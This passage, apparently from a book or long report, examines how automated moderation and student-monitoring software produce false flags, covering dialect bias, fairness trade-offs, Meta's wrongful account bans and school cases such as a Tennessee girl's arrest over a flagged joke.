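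Halevy and colleagues added a classifier trained on African American English (AAE). When the general classifier flags a tweet, another program estimates whether the tweet is in AAE. If so, the AAE classifier makes the final decision. On one of the collections, this lowered the false positive rate for AAE from 22.9% to 18.3% without reducing overall accuracy. But the test set contained only about 17 harmless AAE tweets, so the improvement amounts to less than one tweet on average.

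Kim and colleagues report a more complete fix. When they trained a filter only on standard English, its false positive rates on the five dialects differed from its rate on standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When dialect made up 1% of the training data, the difference fell to about 0.1 points. The test was probably too easy to show that so little dialect data would be enough in practice. The harmless requests all began as photo captions, and the same language model wrote all the dialect versions, so the filter may have learned one model's imitation of a dialect, which varies much less than the language of real speakers.

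### Fewer false flags can mean less protection

Many people who write in a dialect write mainly to other speakers of it, so a classifier's false flags and the abuse it misses may harm the same community. Suppose speakers of one dialect send 10,000 messages a month on a platform, 200 of them abusive and mostly aimed at other speakers. The classifier catches 160 of the abusive messages and also flags 392 harmless ones. After complaints, the platform raises the threshold for flagging messages in that dialect. False flags drop to 196 a month, but the classifier now catches only 120 abusive messages, so 40 more reach their targets.

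Something similar happened when Halevy and colleagues tested a separate classifier on a combined collection of hate speech. It cut the false positive rate for AAE from 3.5% to 0.8%, but it missed 80% of the AAE tweets labelled hateful, up from 52%. The share missed among other tweets labelled hateful hardly changed (53% and 55%). Some of the extra misses may have been correct decisions, because labellers had marked harmless AAE as hateful. The researchers blamed bad labels for six of the 17 errors they examined on tweets classed as AAE.

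Three of the other errors were toxic tweets that the dialect detector had misclassified as AAE. Two of them were abuse of Black people. The general classifier had flagged them, but a rule meant to protect Black users sent them to the more lenient AAE classifier. That classifier did not flag them, probably because it was trained on few examples of such abuse.

Removing identity words from a blocklist similarly reduces false flags but lets more hate through. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, words such as "gay" and "black" caused many of the word list's false flags, but they also accounted for most of the veiled hate it caught. Labellers' prejudices can also cause both false flags and missed hate. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. They also cite an Amnesty International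 report that Meta's moderation failed to respond appropriately to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia.

The separate thresholds described earlier for milder and harsher responses avoid part of this trade-off. A platform could keep hiding likely abuse at a fairly low score, which protects the recipient, and require much stronger evidence before it suspends the writer. People whose harmless messages were hidden would still lose some of their audience, but the bias would be less likely to get anyone suspended.

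### Equal precision or equal error rates

Even a classifier that understood every dialect equally well would raise a question about fairness if the share of people who really make threats differed between two groups. In general, it could not meet three conditions at once: a flag is equally reliable in both groups, innocent people in both groups face the same risk of being flagged, and the classifier catches the same share of real cases in each group. Alexandra Chouldechova proved this in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a closely related result in 2016. Both papers followed a public dispute about software that American courts use to predict re-offending.

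The first result follows from the formula for precision given earlier. Solving it for the false positive rate q gives:

q = s × π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P

Here s is the sensitivity, π the base rate and P the precision. If s and P are the same in both groups, q must be higher in the group with the higher π.

Take two groups of 100,000 people, with a base rate of 1% in group A and 2% in group B. The classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 50% in both groups. In group A, it catches 800 of the 1,000 real cases. Since half of its flags are wrong, it also flags 800 of the 99,000 innocent people, or 0.8%. In group B, it catches 1,600 of the 2,000 real cases and flags 1,600 of the 98,000 innocent people, or 1.6%. An innocent member of group B is therefore about twice as likely to be flagged.

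The operator can choose which inequality to accept. The next table shows the options for group B if nothing changes for group A.

| What stays equal to group A | Precision in B | Sensitivity in B | False positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and sensitivity | 50% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | 67% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Precision and false positive rate | 50% | 40% | 0.8% |

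In the second row, flags are more reliable in group B, so an officer who treats all flags alike demands stronger evidence against that group. In the third row, the classifier misses 60% of the real cases in group B. If the people it misses mostly threaten other members of group B, that group is less protected.

Kleinberg and colleagues' version concerns scores instead of flags. When scores are calibrated in both groups, the groups can have the same average score among innocent people and the same average score among real cases only if their base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

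The conflict also affects the decision rule from the previous section, which applies one probability threshold to everybody. If the probabilities are calibrated and one group has a higher base rate, a larger share of its innocent members will usually exceed the threshold. Giving innocent people in every group the same risk means requiring more evidence in that group and accepting more missed cases there. Whether a single threshold or equal risk is fairer cannot be settled by mathematics alone. When the sanction is an arrest, equalising the risk to innocent people seems more important, while for a hidden post, protecting readers may matter more.

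A difference in how often groups write abuse cannot justify a score of 6% for "I saw him yesterday" and 95% for "I saw his ass yesterday", because the two sentences mean the same thing. Tests with paired sentences like these are useful because they can reveal a bias without anyone having to know the base rates.

### Where the base rates come from

An operator who defends unequal false positive rates by pointing to unequal base rates has to know those base rates. Base rates are often estimated from labels that may contain the bias in question. For example, Halevy and colleagues' figures of 84% for AAE tweets and 26% for other tweets reflect the keyword search and the labellers' misreadings as well as any real difference.

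Biased labels can make an unfair classifier pass a fairness audit. Suppose the true base rate in the example above is 1% in both groups, but labellers have marked 1,000 innocent members of group B as threats. The measured base rate in group B is then 2%. The classifier flags 80% of the people in group B labelled as threats, which is 800 real threats and 800 mislabelled people. It also flags 1,600 people who were not labelled as threats.

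| Group B | According to the labels | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 1% |
| Correct flags, out of 3,200 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Precision | 50% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 1.6% | 2.4% |

An innocent member of group B is three times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group A, and three-quarters of the flags in group B are wrong. But the auditor measures the same precision and sensitivity in both groups, so the higher false positive rate in group B seems mathematically unavoidable. More test data with the same kind of labels would only make the auditor more confident in this wrong conclusion.

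Uneven monitoring distorts base rates even if every label is correct. Suppose that 1% of students in each of two equal-sized groups write a real threat in a year, and that the school's software reads everything typed on school laptops. Students in the first group write only on those laptops, while students in the second write half of their messages, including half of their threats, on computers at home. The school's records will show twice as many threats from the first group. If the school uses those records to decide whom to watch more closely, it will find still more threats in that group, and the difference in its records will grow even though both groups write threats at the same rate.

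## How often do platforms ban the wrong accounts?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes an error rate for the posts it removes. Its error rate for account bans is unknown and can't be calculated from the rate for posts, because Meta may ban an account for a dozen removed posts, for a single one, or for something another person did.

### Routes to a ban

The slowest route is to accumulate strikes. According to Meta, a Facebook user's second to sixth strikes restrict particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh blocks the user from posting anything for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for a week, and the tenth and later strikes for 30 days each. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, strikes expire after a year, and several posts removed at once may count as one strike.

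Users may struggle to find out how close they are to a ban. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, examined a permanent ban for the first time in 2026. According to its *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta lists the first 30-day restriction after five strikes on one page and after ten on another. Instagram has no temporary suspensions. A user who collects strikes there loses the ability to broadcast live, which many people never use, and the next penalty is losing the account.

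Meta disables accounts immediately for the most serious violations, without first issuing strikes. Outside the strike system, reviewers decide case by case, weighing factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board considered these factors far too open-ended.

People can also lose an account because of its connections, without having written anything. Under Meta's *Account Integrity* policy, the company may disable any account that belongs to the owner of a disabled one, or that has a "close linkage" with a network of accounts that break the rules. Meta says it may also act against people who liked or saved violating posts, or who belonged to a group it removed for severe violations.

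These rules make sense against spammers, who open new accounts as fast as Meta closes the old ones. But they also multiply mistakes. Suppose someone has three accounts, each with an independent 1% chance of a wrongful ban in a given year. Without linking, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. If a ban on any one triggers bans on the others, the chance is about 3%. The link can also be wrong. SiliconANGLE (2023) described Facebook users who lost their profiles after strangers' spam accounts on Instagram somehow became linked to them.

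### How wrong strikes add up

Requiring several strikes protects people who post occasionally much more than people who post all day. Suppose a platform bans anyone who gets five strikes in a year. The next table shows the chance of a ban for people who never break a rule, at two rates of wrongful strikes, assuming that errors are independent and nobody appeals.

| Posts and comments in a year | One wrong strike per 1,000 posts | One wrong strike per 5,000 posts |
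|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.02% | almost zero |
| 2,000 | 5% | 0.006% |
| 5,000 | 56% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 5% |

Someone who posts ten times as often as the person in the first row has more than two thousand times the risk of a ban. The risk also falls steeply when the platform improves its software. If the software makes a fifth as many errors, the risk for a person with 5,000 posts falls by a factor of about 150.

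People whose writing a classifier keeps misreading can be wrongly banned after far fewer posts than other people. If one in 100 of their posts draws a wrong strike, someone who writes 500 posts a year has a 56% chance of a ban.

Meta gives one wrong removal per 1,000 posts as an upper limit for its own platforms, not as an estimate of the true rate. Meta doesn't give a strike for every removal, and it cancels the strike if it later restores the post. The restrictions also slow people down before they reach a ban. The table therefore shows how the risk grows, but it can't be used to estimate how many people Meta bans by mistake.

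### Meta from January 2025 to July 2026

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove less content and make fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the estimate behind the change, which is that one or two in every ten of the company's millions of daily removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. Meta switched off the automated systems that made too many errors while it worked on them, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several reviews before a removal.

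Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Some of this came from removing less, since a platform that removes half as many posts with the same precision makes half as many mistakes. But the share of violating content stayed about the same in most categories, with small increases on Facebook in bullying and in violent images, so the higher thresholds for removal seem to have exposed readers to little more of it.

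Later reports give precision directly. Staff estimate it by labelling a sample of the items that Meta acted on, as Meta's *Precision* explains. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Instagram's share of wrong removals therefore fell from as much as 13% to about 8% in nine months. During that period, a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

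Meta prefers to stress that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. One in ten removals could still be wrong, for the same reason that a classifier with a low false positive rate can have low precision. Even at that rate, Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or over half a million a day across the two platforms, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*.

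While these figures were improving, tens of thousands of people were complaining that Meta had banned them by mistake. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC in 2025, and the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes several of their cases. Many had received a notice accusing them of breaking the rules on child sexual exploitation. One was a former teacher from London, whom the article calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May, and the BBC understands that a human moderator then checked the case and confirmed the ban. Instagram apologised and restored his account at the end of July, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about him.

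Meta admitted to a technical problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one. However, it often reversed bans that the BBC asked about. These reversals are good evidence that wrongful bans happened, but only weak evidence of how common they were, because people with a grievance chose to come forward and the BBC chose which cases to raise. Meta had reported removing 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. If even 1% of those removals were wrong, more than 6,000 people would have faced the same accusation as Ryan.

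In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its enforcement during the next few years, and that it would rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promised to deploy them only where they consistently outperformed its current methods. Later that month, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported another wave of complaints, beginning in the Philippines, from many people who lost their Facebook and Instagram accounts at the same moment. The complaints don't show whether the new systems were responsible.

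The New York Times' *What Happened When Meta Used A.I. to Ban Accounts* (2026) followed in July. Its interviewees included Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026). Meta accused her of fraud and deception, rejected her appeal a week later, and told her she could not request another review. By then, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

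### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes than whom?

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. If so, they are better on both counts, which a platform can't achieve just by moving a threshold. The gain is modest, however. If staff made 910 correct removals and 90 wrong ones, a precision of 91%, the new tools would make 1,001 correct removals and 78 wrong ones, a precision of about 93%.

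Roberts also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about. If that is right, the cases are not evidence against the new tools. But it also means that human staff are the wrong comparison. Hanson would want to know whether the new tools make fewer mistakes than the old ones did, which the 13% figure doesn't show.

The two percentages also don't distinguish between wrongly hiding a comment and wrongly closing an account. A system could make 13% fewer mistakes overall while making more mistakes that end a business. Meta's own tests suggest that the gains are uneven, because 13% is far below the 60% it reported for sexual solicitation. If the 13% is a rate per decision, and cheap software leads Meta to make twice as many decisions, the total number of mistakes rises by 74%.

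### Few of the known cases are about words

The next table lists the reason Meta gave in the best-documented cases and what is known about the material behind it.

| Account holder | Meta's stated reason | What the case was about |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed man in the Oversight Board's case | Threats of violence | Two images with a bullseye over a journalist's face, plus slurs in other posts |
| Camille Hanson | Fraud and deception | Business conduct |
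| Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York | Child exploitation material | Hackers had seized the accounts |
| "Lucia", a student in Texas | Child sexual exploitation | Unknown; she suspects a photo of herself and an adult friend in bikini tops |
| "Ryan" | Child sexual exploitation | Unknown |
| Duncan Edmonstone, a cancer patient in England | Cybersecurity | Unknown |

The first case is the only one in which the user's words clearly contributed to the ban, and the Board agreed with that ban but criticised Meta for acting too slowly. Nobody reviewed the two threats properly until the journalist complained to people she knew at Meta, so the harmful error for her was a false negative.

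None of the other cases shows a text classifier misreading what somebody wrote. Outsiders can rarely check for such errors, because platforms seldom share the content. MyJoyOnline reports that Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 ban cases that one European appeals body received. Total ban counts can't be used to estimate the error rate either, because most bans are not about speech. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta acted against 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook (Meta, 2026).

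The cases are still relevant to speech because strikes for words feed into the same system of bans, links and notices. They show how that system treats people after an error, but they can't show how often a joke or a line of dialect triggers it.

### Voice chat in online games

Voice chat moderators have only players' speech to judge. In 2023, Activision, the publisher of the shooting game *Call of Duty*, began using software called ToxMod to monitor what players say to one another during matches. ToxMod, made by Modulate, reports suspected abuse with a category and a severity rating, and Activision decides on the sanction. Activision allows players to insult each other's skill but not their race or sexuality.

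In a January 2024 progress report, Activision said it did not rely on complaints alone because only about one player in five reported abusive behaviour. By then, it had sanctioned more than two million accounts for voice or text chat. That October, it said that exposure to abusive voice chat had fallen by 43% since January and that 80% of the players it had sanctioned for voice chat had not offended again.

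Wrongful sanctions push up the last figure, so it does not prove that sanctions work. If 800 of 1,000 sanctioned players are never caught again, and all 1,000 were guilty, then 80% of the offenders stopped. But if 300 of the 1,000 were innocent and the software never wrongly flags them again, those 300 are among the 800 counted as not reoffending. Only 500 of the 700 real offenders stopped, or 71%. A system that sanctions more innocent players can therefore show a higher rate of reform. Players who quit the game or stop speaking also count as successes.

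Activision did not publish a false positive rate with these figures, and it had no comparison group of similar offenders it did not sanction. The fall in exposure is harder to dismiss because it concerns what other players heard. But the same kind of software that triggers the sanctions also measures exposure, and Activision changed its enforcement during the year.

### What people lose and what bans achieve

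Wrongly banned users can lose income and access to support groups as well as an audience. Yassmine Boussihmed, who owns a dress shop in Eindhoven, told the BBC that she lost clients and an account she had built up over five years. Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, spent 12 days shut out of the private groups where patients compare treatments. Knowles (2026), in *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*, spoke to a mother near Chicago who could not reach the support group for her diabetic daughter. In Europe, a ban may extend to WhatsApp, which many people need for work and childcare. A researcher's comment to the Oversight Board (2026) describes lost earnings "in the thousands".

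An accusation of child sexual exploitation does further harm. Ryan was afraid that the police would knock on his door, and he spent months under suspicion, which restoring his photographs and followers could not undo. In the decision rule, the harm from the accusation counts towards C, so a platform should demand more certainty before banning someone for child sexual exploitation than for spam, even though the sanction is the same.

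These costs have to be weighed against whatever abuse the bans prevent. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) studied what happened after Reddit closed two large forums, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism against Black people. More of the forums' members left Reddit than expected. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech afterwards, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

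Some people continue their abuse on other platforms after a ban. *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali et al., 2021) tracked people who moved to Gab, a lightly moderated network, after Twitter or Reddit suspended them. They posted more on Gab and were more toxic, but their potential audience was smaller. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied a community of Donald Trump supporters and a community of incels that moved from Reddit to their own sites. Activity fell in both groups, but the remaining Trump supporters showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. A ban may therefore protect the platform's other users but do little for the person banned, or even harden them. This is a serious drawback if the aim is to prevent violent attacks rather than insults.

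Banning someone over a borderline score differs from closing a notorious forum. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) studied a closer case, automatic action on borderline comments, in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, which covers 412 million Facebook comments. They compared comments that scored just above the threshold for action with comments just below it. The two groups are nearly alike except in what the software did to them. Deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking by its writer and, in short threads, by other people too. Hiding a comment had no clear effect.

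Telling people what they did wrong may also help. Bickert (2023), in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, defended a more lenient strike system on the ground that explaining removals helps prevent re-offending. But the man in the Oversight Board's case kept breaking the rules despite repeated warnings, and Meta restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, before disabling it. The restrictions had only stopped him from broadcasting live, and the offences the Board describes were ordinary posts. The Board suggested making such an account read-only for a time, which would have stopped the posts and which Meta could have reversed if it turned out to be wrong.

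## What has the monitoring of students' writing led to?

A school that misreads a student's message can close the student's account, as a platform can, but it can also suspend the student, phone the parents or call the police. Thousands of American school districts now scan what students write on school accounts and devices, according to the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). Newsday reports that about 1,500 districts use Gaggle, one of the best-known products. Gaggle and its competitor Lightspeed Alert look for signs that students might hurt themselves or others. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) links the spread of such software to a youth suicide crisis that schools have too little money and too few staff to handle.

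### How an alert reaches the school

Gaggle monitors students through their school accounts, while Lightspeed also installs software on school devices. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) compared the websites of 14 companies that sell such monitoring. Twelve said they monitor students around the clock, at home as well as at school. Five, including Gaggle, said they cover some activity on students' own computers and phones. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, a study that used data from the provider Bark, gives an email to a friend, a conversation in Google Drive and a Google search as examples of the material monitored.

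Students may get in trouble even for words they delete. At a Florida school that tested Lightspeed Alert, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it, but the software had already detected it. A student journalist told Lurye that the two "were taken away like five minutes later".

In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle searched for words such as "suicide", "self-harm", "bomb" and "gun", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. It also used AI and human moderators to scan pictures, videos, attachments and links. O'Daffer and colleagues found human teams reviewing flags at only six of the 14 companies, and they list Gaggle among the companies without one. Their information came from company websites in early 2024, which may explain the disagreement with the newspaper.

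The school receives an alert with the student's name and the flagged material. Ten of the companies send alerts outside school hours to staff the school has chosen in advance, and Gaggle's alerts often reach their phones late at night. Gaggle and a competitor, Netsweeper, say they also contact the police "as needed" after hours. In those cases, a company employee who has never met the student may decide whether to involve the police.

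Four companies go beyond single alerts and give each student a "wellness" or "risk" score, which is close to the "character judgment" that Perspective's documentation told websites to avoid. Securly, another of the 14, has a much milder feature that detects harassing words as a student types them and suggests that the student reconsider before sending.

### What Lawrence's figures measure

Companies rarely disclose how many of their alerts are false, so outsiders depend on districts that keep their own records, as Lawrence did. In ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, according to an Associated Press analysis of the records. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

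Gaggle also wrongly flagged photographs from one class as nudity and automatically deleted them from the students' Google Drives. The principal's office called the students in, and those who had kept copies could show that the software was wrong. Another student, Natasha Torkzaban, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health". The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts.

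If almost two-thirds of the alerts were non-issues, precision was a little over one-third. The false positive rate and the number of missed cases could be almost anything. The next table shows two invented districts that each receive 1,200 alerts, 400 of them real.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless items scanned | 1 million | 10 million |
| Real cases missed | 50 | 4,000 |
| Precision | 33% | 33% |
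| False positive rate | 0.08% | 0.008% |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 9% |

District A's software finds nearly all the students who are in trouble, while District B's misses more than nine in ten of them. Lawrence's published figures are consistent with either case. To know which case it is in, Lawrence would need to know how much text its software scanned and how many students in trouble the software never flagged.

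The precision figure also depends on what officials counted as a non-issue. They may have dismissed some students who were hiding their distress, or treated a gloomy poem as a real concern.

Lawrence's figure also combines different kinds of alert. Suppose 1,100 of the 1,200 alerts concern distress and 380 of those are right, while the other 100 concern planned violence and only one is right. Overall precision is 32%, but a head teacher who applies that figure to an alert about violence overestimates the danger about thirtyfold. Because distress is far more common than planned attacks, software can be fairly reliable when it flags distress even if almost all its alerts about planned attacks are wrong.

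### Psychiatric examinations in Polk County

Polk County, Florida, has more than 100,000 students. Over four years, its school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts, which led to 72 involuntary cases under the state's Baker Act, according to Lurye. The Act lets authorities require a mental health evaluation of someone who poses a risk to themselves or others. By comparison, the Secret Service's study of school violence covered 41 attacks nationwide over ten years.

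About one alert in seven therefore ended in an involuntary examination. This proportion measures how often alerts led to sanctions, so it can't be read as precision. Some of the 72 children may have been close to suicide, and others may have made a remark that officers took too seriously. The other 430 or so alerts may include cases where a counsellor helped the child, as well as false alarms.

Lawrence received more than ten times as many alerts per month as Polk's safety programme, but the two figures are not comparable. Different settings could explain the gap, or Polk's figure may cover only the alerts serious enough to reach safety officers.

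Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and unhelpful. In the Allegheny County study described earlier, hospitalization made violence and suicide more likely in cases where doctors disagreed about whether to hospitalize someone. Those results come from a different state and do not show what happened to Polk's students, but they are a reason to follow up on the 72 before counting them as successes.

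### Correct alerts can also do harm

Reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, what kind of content Gaggle flagged. The district accidentally gave them links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which anyone with a link could open without a password. Students had written about suicide attempts and other intimate matters.

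At least six of the students were potentially outed to school officials after writing about being gay or transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate said a self-harm alert from Gaggle had outed one student to their family. Durham's school board stopped using the software because it did not think the benefit justified the loss of trust in adults.

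The self-harm alert in Durham may have been correct. Better precision would not prevent this kind of harm, because it comes from who reads the student's words afterwards. Under the earlier decision rule, a district would have to subtract this harm from the benefit of finding a real case.

Gaggle has since changed its system so that after 72 hours only people logged in to a Gaggle account can open the screenshots. The company says the links must work without a login until then so that emergency contacts can respond quickly at night.

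### A joke about Thursday

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account. They teased her about her tanned complexion and called her "Mexican", which she is not. When one of them asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning.

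Simonson and Riess report in *Parents sue Tennessee governor and school district* that, according to the family's lawsuit, staff at a juvenile detention centre strip-searched the girl and made her shower in front of a camera. People there asked whether she had ever had sex, an abortion or suicidal thoughts. She spent the night in a cell, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. "I thought you hated me," she later told her mother, Lesley Mathis.

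The school suspended Mathis's daughter. A court put the girl under house arrest for eight weeks, required a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days. Mathis told Lurye that her daughter's words were "wrong" and "stupid", but that the rest of the conversation showed they were no threat.

Tennessee had passed a zero-tolerance law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Students found to have made such a threat also faced a year's expulsion. The law covers statements that a "reasonable person" would conclude could lead to the death or serious injury of two or more people, which seems to leave room for judgment. But according to ProPublica, the school board argued in court that it had to suspend the girl and call the police whether or not the threat was serious.

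On the board's reading, a school must call the police however unlikely a threat is to be real. A better classifier might have given the joke a 0.01% probability of being a real threat, but the school would still have had to report it. Judge Aleta Trauger wrote that this reading "leads to absurdity". She asked what the board would have done if the girl had threatened to cast a magical killing spell.

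Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the software as intended, to find early signs of a problem and intervene before it reaches the police. "I wish that was treated as a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment," he told Lurye. The school and the police did decide what to do with the alert, but a company that sells alerts to schools bound by a mandatory reporting law can foresee that some alerts will go to the police.

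The law could produce similar results without any software. In the same district and month, a fellow student accused a 14-year-old boy of threatening to shoot up the school. The boy denied it and spent four days in detention. According to the lawsuit, his principal told the family, "We don't think of you as a threat."

In that case, another child had to make an accusation, but with Gaggle, a joke among friends can reach the school even if no one in the conversation was worried enough to report it. A reporting law and monitoring software are therefore more dangerous together than either is alone, because the software picks up many more remarks that are then treated as threats under the law.

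A lawsuit over another arrest in the same county suggests such cases were common. According to Tennessee Lookout (2024), the lawsuit cites an unnamed court-appointed psychiatrist who had interviewed about 50 students in similar cases since the autumn of 2023 and thought none of them should have been arrested. This is one side's account of what the psychiatrist said, and it doesn't show how many of the 50 cases began with software.

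### The case for monitoring

Officials in Lawrence say the technology detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Anne Costello, a school board member, defended it: "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good." Many parents would accept hundreds of pointless alerts about homework if the technology saved even a few of those students' lives.

Students' writing can also be the only warning adults get. Many of the school attackers the Secret Service studied had posted or sent something worrying online. Software that monitors school accounts could have caught only some of these posts and messages, but it works at night and does not depend on a classmate coming forward. Lightspeed's chief of staff, Amy Bennett, told Lurye that the software helps understaffed schools to be "proactive rather than punitive".

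A precision of one-third is also quite good if an alert leads only to a private talk with a counsellor. Under the decision rule, a school can justify two unnecessary talks for each student who needs one. O'Daffer and colleagues cite research in which most parents, teachers and school administrators supported monitoring for risks of harm, though students' views were mixed. Supporters also argue that students shouldn't expect unlimited privacy on a school computer.

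The number of threats detected doesn't measure how many deaths were prevented, because a counsellor may already have known about some of the students in Lawrence, and others might have recovered or found help without an alert. The benefit also depends on what staff can do after an alert. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher who co-wrote a RAND report on such software, told reporters that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in schools with too few counsellors.

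### What independent research has found

No independent study has shown that school monitoring measurably lowers suicide rates or violence, according to Newsday. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks in 2023. According to the abstract of their report, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), little is understood about how these programmes work. RAND nevertheless considered them potentially useful for preventing suicide, K-12 Dive reports, and recommended that districts consult their communities and inform families.

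Evidence is lacking partly because base rates are low. Suppose ten in every 100,000 students die by suicide each year and monitoring prevents a fifth of those deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would have to follow about 3.5 million students with the software and 3.5 million without it for a year. No single district could run a study that large. The industry probably could, since Bark alone covered more than five million children by 2021. But districts that buy monitoring may differ from those that don't, so researchers would also need a fair way to compare them.

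The study that used Bark's data reports an association between online risk factors and later suicide-related behaviour, which supports the idea that students' activity contains some warning signs. But a real association can still be far too weak to identify individuals at risk, particularly for something as rare as suicide.

More recent papers have not filled the gap. O'Daffer and colleagues describe a lack of research on whether the products prevent harm, and their study covers what companies advertise, not how well the software performs. *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, published in 2025, concerns MMGuardian, an app for parents rather than schools. The app had identified over 1.5 million cases of potential imminent suicide risk, but nobody had independently validated its alerts. About 15,000 of those cases would be real if 1% were correctly identified,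 and about 750,000 if half were.

*Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* (2026) raises the same base-rate problem for suicide prediction. It adds that false alarms can tire clinicians, cause unnecessary interventions and make patients feel watched. Schools usually have fewer clinically trained staff to sort the alerts.

Surveys can show what students and teachers experience, but not whether particular alerts were right. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigns for digital rights, surveyed 1,030 high school students, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents for its 2025 report, *Hand in hand*. The report describes monitoring as ubiquitous and the harm to students as persistent. Students in the group's earlier survey reported self-censorship, which no district's alert figures include.

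### Which students face more risk

Students who have only a school laptop do all their writing where the software can scan it, while those with their own computers can keep some of it private. O'Daffer and colleagues therefore expect schools to monitor low-income students more heavily. This could inflate those students' share of a district's alerts, as in the earlier example of uneven monitoring.

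Students with disabilities and LGBTQ students are more likely than others to report that monitoring led to discipline, according to LAist. This may be because the software misreads their writing more often, they write more about distress, or staff respond more harshly to the same alert. A survey of students cannot distinguish between these explanations, and each would need a different remedy.

The evidence on race is less direct. O'Daffer and colleagues warn that AI monitoring may produce more false positives for Black students, and the dialect studies described earlier make this plausible. But those studies tested other software, and the companies do not publish false positive rates by race.

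Bias can also enter after software flags a student. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, ProPublica and the radio station WPLN found that police were handcuffing and detaining children even though school officials had labelled most of the incidents "low level", with "no evidence of motive". Black students and students with disabilities made up a larger share of those arrested than of the district's students. One boy with an intellectual disability told his teacher that the school would "blow up" if she looked in his backpack. She found a stuffed animal, and an officer handcuffed him anyway. These figures concern threats of all kinds, so they are not evidence about any classifier, but they suggest that equal error rates in the software would not ensure equal treatment.

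### The lawsuits so far

In November 2024, Judge Trauger allowed the Tennessee families' case to proceed, finding it plausible that the school board had violated the students' right to due process by suspending them. The case was still pending in January 2025. According to ProPublica, a charter school in Chattanooga has paid $100,000 to settle a separate suit by the family of an autistic 11-year-old it had reported to the police. That case began with a spoken remark, not with software. Tennessee's lawmakers have limited expulsion to "valid" threats, but ProPublica notes that administrators still decide which threats are valid.

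A later ruling gives schools more freedom to punish students. In December 2025, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee upheld the expulsion of a student known as H.H., as Education Week (2025) reports. The superintendent had not told the school board that the state police considered H.H. no danger. The court held that the board had based its decision on his making "a comment that sounded like a threat", and that whether he was dangerous was a separate question. H.H. made the comment aloud, but the same reasoning could help a school defend punishing a student for writing that a classifier flagged, even when everyone agrees that the student is harmless.

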